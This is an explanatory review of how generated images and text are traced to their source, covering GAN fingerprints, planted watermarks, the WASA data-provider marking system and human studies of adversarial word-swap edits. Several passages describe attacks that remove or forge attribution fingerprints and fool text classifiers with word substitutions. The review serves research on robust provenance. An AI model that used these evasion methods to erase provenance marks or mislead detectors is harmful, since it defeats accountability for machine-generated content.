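# Why text resists the source-attribution and robustness methods developed for images

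## What is source attribution, and why might text need different methods from images?

Source attribution means identifying where a generated image or text came from. It matters because people often cannot tell machine-made material from human work by looking, and many have a practical reason to know. An investigator tracing a false news photograph wants to know which program produced it. A company may suspect that a competitor has copied its model. A publisher may suspect that a chatbot's answers draw on its books, and may want credit or payment.

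Since 2018, researchers have traced generated images to the models that made them, either by detecting patterns too faint to see or by planting such patterns on purpose. In *WASA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced a system that trains a language model to mark its text with the identity of the data provider behind it. They argued that text needs very different methods from images because computers represent the two differently.

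### Pixels and tokens

A computer stores a digital image as a grid of tiny squares called pixels, and usually records each pixel's colour as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high therefore takes 196,608 numbers. If one pixel's red value rises from 120 to 121, nobody looking at the picture would notice. Much the same is true if every number changes by one. If each number can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, there are roughly 3 to the power 196,608 near-identical pictures, and a program can distinguish any two of them.

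Pixel values are technically discrete too, since the file has nothing between 120 and 121. Researchers call images continuous because the steps are fine and the numbers have an order, in which 121 means a little more red than 120. That order makes it easy to measure a perturbation, which is a change to an input or output. One common measure is the largest change to any single number in the grid, so an image in which every number has moved by one is at distance 1 from the original. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of research on text models, calls this kind of measurement straightforward for images but says it is unclear what the distance between two sentences should be.

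A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. It produces text one token at a time:

1. For each token so far, the program looks up an embedding, a list of real numbers that represents that token inside the model.
2. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer yields a score z for every token in the vocabulary.
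3. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary.
4. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Everything before the draw consists of real numbers, which can change by tiny amounts. If a score goes from 2.31 to 2.32, the probabilities shift slightly. But the draw produces one word, such as "mat" or "rug", and the vocabulary has nothing in between. Moving to the next entry in the vocabulary isn't a small change either, because adjacent entries can have unrelated meanings. A later version of the same paper, *WASA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates a vocabulary that begins "aardvark", "aarhus", "aaron", where the first entry is an animal and the second is a Danish city.

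With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token passage has almost five million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token. *Semantic Stealth* (2024), a paper on attacking text classifiers, points out that the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Most of those neighbours are gibberish, and the important number for attribution is how many a reader would accept without noticing anything odd.

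### What counts as a source

Writers on the subject use "source" in several senses, and a method that finds one kind of source may be no use for another.

Model attribution means identifying which model produced an output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it generative attribution in *Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC*. The early image studies did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. The two train against each other, and the generator shifts its settings in the direction that makes the discriminator fail more often. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps.

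*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes model attribution for text as a search over candidate models. Given a text y and a request x, the task is to find the model Mᵢ with the highest P(y | Mᵢ, x), the probability that the model would answer x with y. Suppose one model would produce a certain paragraph with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ and another with probability 10⁻⁴³. Both probabilities are tiny, but the first model is a thousand times more likely to be the source.

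Wang, Lu and their co-authors use "source attribution" to mean training-data attribution, which is identifying whose training data an output derives from. They treat each sizeable collection, such as all the papers from one branch of physics or the full text of one novel, as coming from one data provider. They leave out single documents and sentences, which hold too little text for a model to learn what is distinctive about them. They also distinguish source attribution from data provenance, which means determining whether a provider's data was used in training at all. A patient who refused to let a hospital train a diagnostic model on their records would want to know whether the records were used anyway, and might not care which outputs derive from them.

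Texts can have the same source under model attribution but different sources under training-data attribution. For example, if one model has learned from ten novelists, model attribution gives the same answer for every text it writes, but training-data attribution may trace those texts to ten different novelists.

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Images* uses "source" in a third sense, to mean the customer who used a service to create a picture. Each customer's pictures carry a different mark. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (2025) describes the equivalent for text, where the hidden message is the user's ID.

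### Fingerprints and watermarks

Evidence of any source can be a passive fingerprint or a watermark. A passive fingerprint is a statistical trace that a model leaves in its outputs without anyone adding it. *From Text to Source* (Antoun et al., 2024) reports detectable signatures in generated text that help identify particular models and model families. A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately adds to an output, or to training data, to recognise it later.

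Pang and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "posterior-based" and "prior-based", and describe a trade-off. An investigator can look for a passive fingerprint in the output of any existing model without its developer's cooperation, but the result is only a probability or a ranking of possible sources. A watermark gives a more explicit answer because the investigator only has to identify which known marker the output contains. However, someone has to change the data or the model beforehand, and the marker has to survive any later changes to the output. Many text watermark detectors run a statistical test, so they can produce false positives, reporting a mark in a text that has none. The survey therefore overstates their certainty when it calls attribution by marker deterministic.

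Recognising a planted mark is also a different task from identifying a source. A mark can identify a model, a customer or a data provider, or it can show only that a machine wrote the text. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier text watermarks distinguish machine writing from human writing but cannot identify the data provider.

A good watermark is imperceptible to people, but a program with the right key must be able to detect it. "Imperceptible" and "undetectable" are easy to confuse because writers use "detect" for both readers and programs.

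### Closed and open sets of candidates

An attribution method also needs a list of candidate sources. If the true source is always on the list, the problem is called closed-set, and the method only has to pick the right candidate. In an open-set problem the true source may be missing, so the method must also be able to reject every candidate.

WASA uses a closed set of n data providers and defines the answer as a row of n entries, with a 1 for the source and a 0 for everyone else. Lu and colleagues reason that every generated text must correlate with some provider's data more than with anyone else's, so a source always exists and the system should name it on request. They set aside texts that owe most to the public data the model learned from before any provider contributed, and acknowledge that no recognised provider is the right answer for these.

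Model attribution often has the same limit. Pang and colleagues treat it as sorting texts into classes, one for each known model and one for human authors, which works only if the true source belongs to one of those classes. A text from the open internet may come from an unlisted model, and a method without a "none of these" option will then attribute it to the wrong source, possibly with high confidence. Accuracy figures are also hard to compare when the number of candidates differs, since random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten candidates and 1% of the time with a hundred.

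### The argument about text

The first version of the WASA paper, from October 2023, cited three studies of image attribution and stated that text "requires significantly different approaches", with little explanation. The September 2024 revision, titled *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, added that computer vision techniques cannot be directly applied to language models because people perceive images as continuous and hardly notice small alterations to them, whereas text is discrete and "minor changes can be easily detected and can significantly alter the semantic integrity". The main text of the 2025 version omits this passage but still cites the image studies and describes attribution for generated text as an open problem.

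The passage contains three premises:

1. Small changes to an image go unseen.
2. Readers notice small changes to a text.
3. Small changes to a text alter its meaning.

From these the authors conclude that image methods do not transfer directly to text. "Directly" leaves room for methods that somebody has adapted.

The second and third premises are separate claims. A reader who sees "recieve" will notice the mistake and still understand the sentence. But if a contract says "now" where it should say "not", the reader may miss the error, even though it reverses the meaning of the clause. The third premise is also weaker in the original wording than my numbered version might suggest, because "can" means only that some small changes damage meaning.

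 The conclusion needs more than that. It needs a shortage of edits that escape the reader's notice and also leave the meaning alone.

This reasoning predates WASA and comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, though a person would judge them unchanged. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) lists three reasons attackers cannot directly reuse image methods on text: text is discrete, readers notice small changes to it, and those changes can alter its meaning. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) makes nearly the same point, with the example of a single substituted word that changes a sentence's meaning.

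This ancestry may explain why the 2024 passage mentions both inputs and outputs but then describes only a model's inputs. Attackers make small changes to inputs, whereas attribution starts from an output. The comparison has a second weakness, since the image studies try to identify which GAN made a picture, while WASA tries to identify whose data lies behind a text. An image method could fail at the WASA task because it was designed for a different task, whatever the difference between pixels and tokens.

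The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that attribution works by making small changes to the output. All three premises are about changes, so they bear on attribution only if somebody has to alter an image or text slightly. This accurately describes a watermark that an editor adds to a finished work. It fits less obviously when an investigator reads a passive fingerprint, because nobody has altered anything, or when a watermark is applied while the model is still choosing tokens, because no finished text exists yet. In those cases, all three premises could be true without establishing the argument's conclusion. The following sections test the premises and this assumption against the evidence on images and text.

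## How are generated images traced to the model that made them?

Wang and colleagues cite three papers in arguing that image techniques do not carry over to text. All three try to identify the model that generated an image. The earliest takes its method from camera forensics. Manufacturing flaws make some pixels in a camera's sensor respond to light slightly more than their neighbours. These flaws differ between sensors, so each camera leaves its own faint pattern on every photograph it takes. Analysts estimate the pattern from a batch of the camera's photographs and then look for it in new ones.

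A generated image has no sensor pattern, but a GAN passes every image it makes through the same long series of filters. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) suspected that these filters would leave their own pattern.

### Averaging away the picture

Their method starts by removing most of the visible scene. A denoising filter f produces a smoothed copy of image Xᵢ, and subtracting the copy from the original leaves a residual, which looks like faint static:

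Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ)

Marra and colleagues treat the residual as the sum of a fingerprint F, which is the same in every image from that GAN, and a remainder Wᵢ, which varies from image to image:

Rᵢ = F + Wᵢ

They then estimate the fingerprint by averaging the residuals of N images:

F̂ = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ

Averaging cancels content because the remainders differ from image to image. At one pixel, the remainder might be +3 in the first image, −2 in the second and +1 in the third. If these values are independent and have no overall positive or negative bias, the typical size of their average over N images shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 512 images, it is about 23 times smaller than the typical remainder in a single image. The fingerprint adds the same value every time, so averaging leaves it at full strength. Estimates from two or eight images were still mostly noise, but those from 512 had a stable,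 almost repeating texture.

To test a new image, the program computes its residual and correlates it with each estimated fingerprint. It shifts the residual and the fingerprint, both grids of numbers, to an average of zero, scales them to length one, multiplies them value by value and adds up the products. Unrelated grids give a result close to zero.

A fingerprint can be detected in a single image's residual, even though the residual is mostly noise, because the image contains so many pixel values. Suppose the fingerprint is only a twentieth as strong as the noise around it. Its correlation with the residual will be about 0.05. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and if they were all independent, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.002. Neighbouring pixels are related, which makes chance correlations larger, but the combined evidence from so many values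 is still strong.

The first experiment compared two GANs, one that turned pictures of oranges into apples and one that generated kitchens. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that an image correlates better with its own GAN's fingerprint than a randomly chosen image does with the wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The AUCs for the two GANs were 0.990 and 0.998.

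A larger experiment covered 20 GAN networks and two real cameras, with 488 test images from each. Picking the closest fingerprint identified the right source 90.3% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for random guessing. Much of the error came from two networks that shared the same generator weights. Light JPEG compression, as in a high-quality camera photo, lowered accuracy only to 90.1%.

This evidence has a weakness, because averaging preserves anything the images have in common, and many of these networks generated different subjects. The method could therefore have partly picked up traces of apples or kitchens that the denoising filter missed. The repeating texture of the fingerprints suggests that they come from the generator instead, but a cleaner test would compare models that generate the same subject.

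### Why a model leaves a trace

*On Attribution of Deepfakes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in theory, attribution would be impossible if two GANs learned the distribution of real pictures perfectly, because their outputs would follow the same distribution and no test could tell them apart. In practice, training data are noisy and incomplete, networks have limited capacity, and training can reach many different solutions. Each model therefore makes slightly different errors, which attribution methods use to identify it.

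One method searches, for each candidate GAN, for the random input that comes closest to reproducing the suspect image. The GAN that gets closest is the likely source, and on generated faces this was right 97.62% of the time. Unlike averaging, which needs only images from each candidate model, the search needs access to the models themselves.

### Letting a network find the pattern

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the hand-designed procedure with a classifier. They trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across an image, on 100,000 labelled pictures from each of five sources: four GANs of different designs and a collection of real photographs. They tested it on another 10,000 pictures from each. All four GANs had learned from the same celebrity faces, so subject matter could no longer reveal the source.

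The classifier identified the correct source for 99.43% of the faces, compared with 86.61% for the averaging method. The gap was wider on pictures of bedrooms, where the classifier scored 98.58% and the averaging method 67.84%.

The researchers then tested more similar models by training ten copies of one GAN design on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values. With real photographs as an eleventh class, the classifier's accuracy was still 99.14%. When two copies also shared a seed, the classifier could do no better than guess, as expected if the models are identical. Changing even one photograph in a training set of 100,000 produced a distinguishable model, because the change alters one training step and, through it, the later ones.

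The pattern was spread across the whole picture. A version of the classifier that used only patches of 24 by 24 pixels from each face was right 99.24% of the time. Fine detail carried more of the signal than coarse shapes did at the same resolution. Even so, accuracy on faces shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels was 67.44%, compared with 9.1% for guessing.

A signal that is mostly in fine detail is easy to disturb. Yu, Davis and Fritz tested the classifier on faces altered in several ordinary ways, then retrained it on pictures altered the same way and tested it again. The results below are for the ten same-design GANs plus real photographs.

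| Change to the test images | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 9.14% | 93.02% |
| Blur | 49.64% | 97.20% |
| Cropping | 46.80% | 98.28% |
| JPEG compression | 8.77% | 88.02% |
| New lighting | 94.02% | 98.66% |
| Random combination | 19.31% | 72.64% |

Noise and compression reduced the original classifier's accuracy to chance. The compression was often heavy enough to see, but a viewer could easily miss the noise, which had a standard deviation of about 2 to 4.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

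The retrained classifier's 93% success rate shows that the noise had not destroyed the whole fingerprint. The first classifier had relied on the parts that noise covers up. This retraining resembles adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. The researchers assumed that the investigator knows what kind of alteration to expect, which limits the approach. The averaging method held up better against noise at first, at 57.88%, but gained only about six points when the researchers adapted it to noisy images.

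### Hiding a message in the training images

Passive fingerprints come from a model's flaws, and better models may have fewer of them. A classifier also recognizes only the models in its training set. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues, 2020) responded to these limits by planting a signal deliberately. The method was designed for developers who publish a model for anyone to download. A user running the model at home could skip a separate step that stamps each finished picture, so the mark was meant to be part of what the model had learned.

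They began by training two networks together. An encoder E takes an image x and a string w of 100 bits, and produces a near-identical image that contains the string. A decoder D tries to read the string back. Training minimises the sum of two losses, L_BCE + λ·L_MSE, where

L_BCE = −(1/n) Σ [wₖ log ŵₖ + (1 − wₖ) log(1 − ŵₖ)]

L_MSE = ‖E(x, w) − x‖²

In the first loss, n is the number of bits and ŵₖ is the decoder's estimate of the probability that bit k is a 1. If the bit is a 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. (The published formula omits the minus sign, so training with it as printed would reward wrong answers.) The second loss adds up the squared changes to the pixel values, which penalises the encoder for altering the picture. The number λ sets the balance between making the mark readable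 and keeping it faint.

The developer next chooses one string, encodes it as a mark in every training image, and trains the GAN in the usual way. The discriminator learns to separate training images from generated ones, and images without the mark are easier to reject. The generator therefore learns to reproduce the mark, along with everything else the training images have in common, without being given the string.

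The decoder could then read the string from images the GAN generated. For three GAN designs trained on faces, it recovered 98% or 99% of the bits. The lowest figure was 93%, for one design trained on bedrooms. With two older hiding tools, which adjust the frequency values in a JPEG file, only 51% and 53% of the bits were correct, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A mark therefore has to be a pattern that the generator will learn to copy, as well as being invisible.

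Image quality, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, barely changed. This metric compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when they are more alike. In the worst case the distance rose from 45.22 to 48.97, and in one case it fell slightly.

Because the decoder makes some errors, the researchers needed a rule for deciding when a string matches. They asked how often an unmarked picture would agree with a given string in at least k of n bits by luck, if each decoded bit were a fair coin flip:

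Pr(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · 0.5ⁿ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For 75 matches out of 100, the probability is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in 3.5 million. A decoder can therefore get a quarter of the bits wrong and still provide strong evidence. If a developer registered 1,000 strings, the chance that an unmarked picture would match any of them this closely would still be below 3 in 10,000.

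These figures depend on the coin-flip assumption. The method made no mistakes in a test on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated images. This supports the assumption, but the sample is far too small to confirm an error rate of one in millions. The method also attributed every generated image to the right one of four marked models. The earlier classifier correctly attributed only 17% to 27% of face images in a comparison where half the images came from models it had not trained on.

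The planted string withstood much ordinary damage to the images. In faces from one GAN, at least 75 bits survived JPEG compression down to quality 50 out of 100, cropping from 128 pixels a side to 86, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about 13 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Altering the model's weights could weaken the string, but by the time the match fell below 75%, the quality measure had worsened more than fivefold. Outsiders trying to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones were right about half the time, even with access to the encoder and decoder.

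Of the cited works, this third paper is the closest to Wang and colleagues' system, which also marks training material and relies on the model to reproduce the mark. But in the third paper, every image in a GAN's training set carries the same string, so the string identifies the model rather than a data provider.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Tracing images through marked training data became harder when diffusion models replaced GANs. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński et al., 2025) tested whether marks in one model's images survive when another model is trained on them. The marks could carry over when the second model worked directly on pixels. They disappeared in latent diffusion models, which first compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers and learn from that. The marks were lost either in the compression or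 in the process of repeatedly adding and removing noise that these models use to learn.

A new marking method has since overcome part of the problem. *SERUM* (2026) tested it by training other models on marked images from one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked images, it recognised 96.76% of the outputs from a model called SANA and 77.12% from an older version of Stable Diffusion. The figure for the older version fell to 52.30% when training changed only a small set of added weights. Whether a mark carries over to a model trained on marked images thus depends on the model and on how it is trained.

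Developers who control the generator can use a more direct method. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds the string into the generator's last stage, which turns the compressed grid into a picture. Developers can then issue each customer a copy with its own string without retraining, and the method recovers the strings with more than 99.5% accuracy.

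### Passive fingerprints in newer models

Passive fingerprints can also identify generators newer than GANs, despite the worry that better generators would leave fewer traces. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) introduced Raw-Patch Attribution, which cuts an image into 64-by-64-pixel squares, runs a small classifier on each square and averages the scores. It identified the right model for 98.9% of images in a collection from 25 recent generators, and for 95.0% in a less controlled collection from 27. The best of the other methods tested scored 62.0% and 57.3%.

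Averaging across the squares makes attribution much more accurate. In a smaller experiment with 20 generators, a single square identified the right one 86.9% of the time, and combining all the squares raised this to 98.6%. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 256 squares. As with the earlier GANs, the signal lies in fine local texture. Accuracy held up when the researchers removed the coarse shapes that make up most of what a viewer sees, but collapsed when they removed the fine detail.

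*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further and discards nearly everything visible. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and the method keeps only the last three, which together can change the value by at most 7 out of 255, too little for a viewer to notice. It compares the result with a small library of examples from known generators, so adding a new generator takes only a few pictures. This convenience comes with lower accuracy. When Livne and colleagues ran the method on their 25 generators, it was right 24.0% of the time, which is still six times the rate expected from guessing.

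Raw-Patch Attribution can also reject images from models it was not trained to recognize, though imperfectly. It performs worst on images from a modified version of a known model, which it tends to attribute to the known model with high confidence. When trained on compressed, blurred and resized images, the method scored 98.0% on clean ones, so making it resistant to ordinary damage lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Livne and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to mislead it, and they describe this as an important open task.

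### Public detectors and secret ones

How well a fingerprint survives accidental damage is a poor guide to how well it survives deliberate damage. A photo-sharing site compresses pictures without targeting the fingerprint, but a person hiding a picture's origin can choose alterations with a particular detector in mind. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *SPRINT*, measured the difference on generated faces. They tested removal, which makes the detector attribute an image to any wrong model, and forgery, which makes it attribute the image to a wrong model of the attacker's choosing. They kept the changes small by setting a fixed limit on how far any colour value could move.

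Attackers who knew how seven published detectors worked removed the fingerprints between 32% and 100% of the time. One of the detectors had identified the source of 98.38% of unaltered images, but attackers could always remove the fingerprint and could forge it 99.28% of the time. High accuracy on unaltered images is therefore weak evidence that a fingerprint would be reliable in a dispute.

Yao and Juarez propose using a secret key to select 32 of the 196,608 colour values in an image for each candidate model. The investigator trains a separate network on each model's pictures to predict its 32 values from the whole image. The network learns how pixels in that model's pictures relate to one another, so its predictions are worse for pictures from other sources. The investigator then computes each network's average squared error on a suspect image and attributes the image to the model whose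 network has the smallest error.

The method still relies on a passive fingerprint. An attacker who knows exactly how it works can build a copy, but without the key the copy will almost certainly predict different values. The method identified the source model with 99.17% accuracy across 12 models and 98.83% across six near-identical versions of one model. Attackers who tried to remove or forge the fingerprint succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

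The protection weakens as the attacker learns more of the key. Yao and Juarez found that removal succeeded 1.20% of the time when the attacker knew 8 of the 32 positions, 16.42% with 16, and 68.90% with all 32. They also assumed that the attacker could not repeatedly submit altered images to the real detector and learn from its answers. A public image-checking website would break that assumption. All the models in these experiments generated faces, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

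### What continuity contributes

Wang and colleagues' premise that viewers don't notice small changes to an image explains less of this success than their argument implies. The methods in the first two papers they cite, like the passive methods of 2026, don't alter the output, so they would work just as well if viewers could spot every changed pixel. They depend on an image being a large grid of numbers, which lets a program subtract one image from another, average hundreds of them and add up weak evidence from thousands of positions. Two sentences cannot be subtracted word by word, but text may still have a passive fingerprint of some other kind.

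The premise does apply to the third paper, whose encoder can hide 100 bits only because there are so many ways to change a picture that nobody will see. Anyone who handles the picture afterwards can also make invisible changes, so they can erase a faint signal without anyone noticing. Passive fingerprints are just as vulnerable, as the classifier's collapse under slight noise showed. Yao and Juarez addressed this by making it harder for an attacker to know which of the many invisible changes would matter, rather than by making the fingerprint stronger or more visible.

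## Are small changes to text always noticeable, and do they always change the meaning?

Wang and colleagues' argument holds only if edits that go unnoticed and preserve meaning are much rarer in text than in images. They could be rarer because readers notice most edits to text or because most such edits change the meaning, and the evidence for each explanation varies greatly with the kind of edit.

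### Measuring the size of a change

A colour picture 128 pixels wide and 128 high has 49,152 values. Suppose every one of them moves by 2 levels out of 255. Engineers often express the size of such a change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes. Here it is 4, so the ratio is about 42 dB. A higher ratio means a closer match, and at 42 dB a viewer would struggle to see the difference, even though every value in the file has changed.

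Pixel distance is only a rough guide to what people see. Changing about 20 of the values by 100 levels each also gives 42 dB, but the result is a speck of six or seven discoloured pixels that people might notice. Sliding a detailed picture sideways by one pixel produces a large pixel distance but almost no visible difference. A limit on the largest change to any single value is more dependable. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, researchers adopted this limit for images because a picture should still show the same thing if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A face takes thousands of pixels to show, and no single one matters much.

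Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning or turn it into nonsense. In a sentence about a committee that rejected a plan, replacing "rejected" with "banana" makes nonsense, replacing it with "approved" makes a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and replacing it with "dismissed" stays close to the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million possible one-token substitutions (20 × 49,999). If five of its tokens had one acceptable alternative each, only five of those substitutions would preserve the meaning.

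The simplest measure of change in text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It doesn't track how much the meaning changes. Turning "The drug is safe" into "The drug is not safe" takes four edits, counting the space, while replacing "drug" with "medicine" takes seven and leaves the meaning almost unchanged.

Researchers therefore often compare embeddings instead. They treat two embeddings, u and v, as arrows and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way:

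cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well this measure picks out acceptable replacements. They used word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The measure scored 0.980 at telling suitable synonyms from antonyms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.627 at telling them from synonyms for a different sense of the original word. In the film review "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend".

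Embeddings of whole passages did worse, rating passages with antonyms swapped in about as close to the original as passages with synonyms. Even after Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Many attack programs set their cutoff at about 0.85 or even lower. Chiang and Lee point out that most embedding models were never trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

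These difficulties come from language more than from discreteness. DNA is also discrete. Cells read its four letters in groups of three, and several groups can stand for the same amino acid. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues could therefore define an exact distance between genes, which is zero if two sequences produce the same protein and infinite otherwise. By altering about a tenth of the letters without changing the protein, they cut one gene classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. Language has no table of exact equivalents, so for text they relied instead on embedding distance and a check that the new wording was about as probable as the old.

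### What readers make of altered text

Most of the evidence about readers comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which a program typically swaps words in a text, such as a film review, until a classifier mislabels it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one such program, TextFooler, and claimed that it preserved meaning and grammar. Later studies tested this claim with human readers.

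Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older program in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older program 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one, and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

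In a second test, workers saw single sentences from film reviews, without the originals, and judged whether a computer had altered them. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the genuine ones.

People comparing two long texts that differ in a few words may call them similar without thinking about the differences. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, therefore asked about one word swap at a time. They took 100 swaps from each of four attack programs and showed each swap in a short stretch of the surrounding text. People rated whether the meaning survived on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The programs' average scores ranged from 1.85 to 3.47. TextFooler scored best, but only 24% of its swaps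 reached 5.

An attack usually needs several swaps, and a single bad one can spoil the text. If each swap is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, then all i swaps are acceptable with probability pⁱ. If p is 24%, this probability is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues estimated, based on how many words the programs actually changed, that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning. For TextFooler, they estimated that about 96% of whole attacks failed, compared with 76% of single swaps, so much of the damage comes from combining swaps. They also found that people were more likely to accept swaps with higher embedding similarity, so the measure is useful despite its limitations.

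In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attack programs. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. In the altered texts they suspected, they identified 45% of the changed words, or 52% when told how many words had changed.

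Participants also decided whether each review was positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label for 71.9% of altered reviews and about 89% of unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. Agreement varied widely by program, from 55.4% to 87.5%, with the highest rate close to that for unaltered reviews.

These figures probably exaggerate how noticeable a careful edit would be. An attack program has to use words that mislead a classifier, which are often odd choices, while someone hiding a mark can use the most natural synonym. Morris and colleagues made TextFooler stricter by requiring much higher embedding similarity and checking the grammar. For film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and workers could tell altered sentences from real ones only 58.8% of the time.

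The stricter program succeeded on only 10.6% of the reviews, down from 86.6%. The drop is evidence that harmless edits are scarce, but the other reviews may still have some, because a successful edit also had to fool the classifier, which an edit made to embed a watermark doesn't have to do.

### Edits that readers miss

To notice that a word has been changed, a reader normally needs the original text or a good memory of it. Without either, the reader can only look for wording that seems wrong, and a well-chosen synonym doesn't. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reproduces a film review in which an attack program changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters". Someone who read only the new version would have little reason to suspect that a program had altered it.

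Dyrmishi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated very clear, which is close to the 21.4% for untouched originals. The same people gave both judgements, so suspicion may have lowered some clarity ratings. Even so, many altered texts seem to have passed as ordinary writing.

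Longer documents make edits harder to find. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested 31 master's and doctoral students on altered research papers. The students first saw a clean paper beside an altered one and tried to tell which was which. They then received a single altered paper, learned what kind of edit to look for, and tried to find the paragraph that contained it.

| Kind of edit | Characters changed, in edited sentences | Picked the altered paper | Found the paragraph |
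|---|---|---|---|
| Stray punctuation inside words | 0.7% | 88% | 69% |
| Misspellings | 0.9% | 62% | 96% |
| Similar words, chosen by TextFooler | 7.6% | 63% | 26% |
| Words suggested by a language model | 13.6% | 50% | 8% |
| Sentences rewritten in a biblical style | 131% | 73% | 21% |

The punctuation edits changed the fewest characters and gave the altered paper away most often. The language model's suggestions changed almost 20 times as many, and students did no better than guessing. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to what readers notice, as well as to meaning. (The figure for rewritten sentences exceeds 100% because it counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions.)

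The 50% accuracy figure may rest on few responses, because students answered that they couldn't tell the papers apart in 72% of cases, and the figure evidently leaves those answers out. An edit that nobody notices can still change the meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* describes the language model's swaps as preserving meaning, but one of its examples changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the meaning of the sentence while keeping it fluent.

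Psychologists have found similar lapses in ordinary reading. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), participants read short texts twice and tried to spot words that had changed between readings. The results suggest that readers often retain only part of a word's meaning, and that they retain more detail when the sentence draws attention to the word. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, where readers detected changes more easily when the focus was narrowly on the changed word.

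Pegado and Grainger (2020), in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading*, report that people comparing two brief displays of five words had more trouble noticing when two neighbouring words had swapped places than when other words had replaced them.

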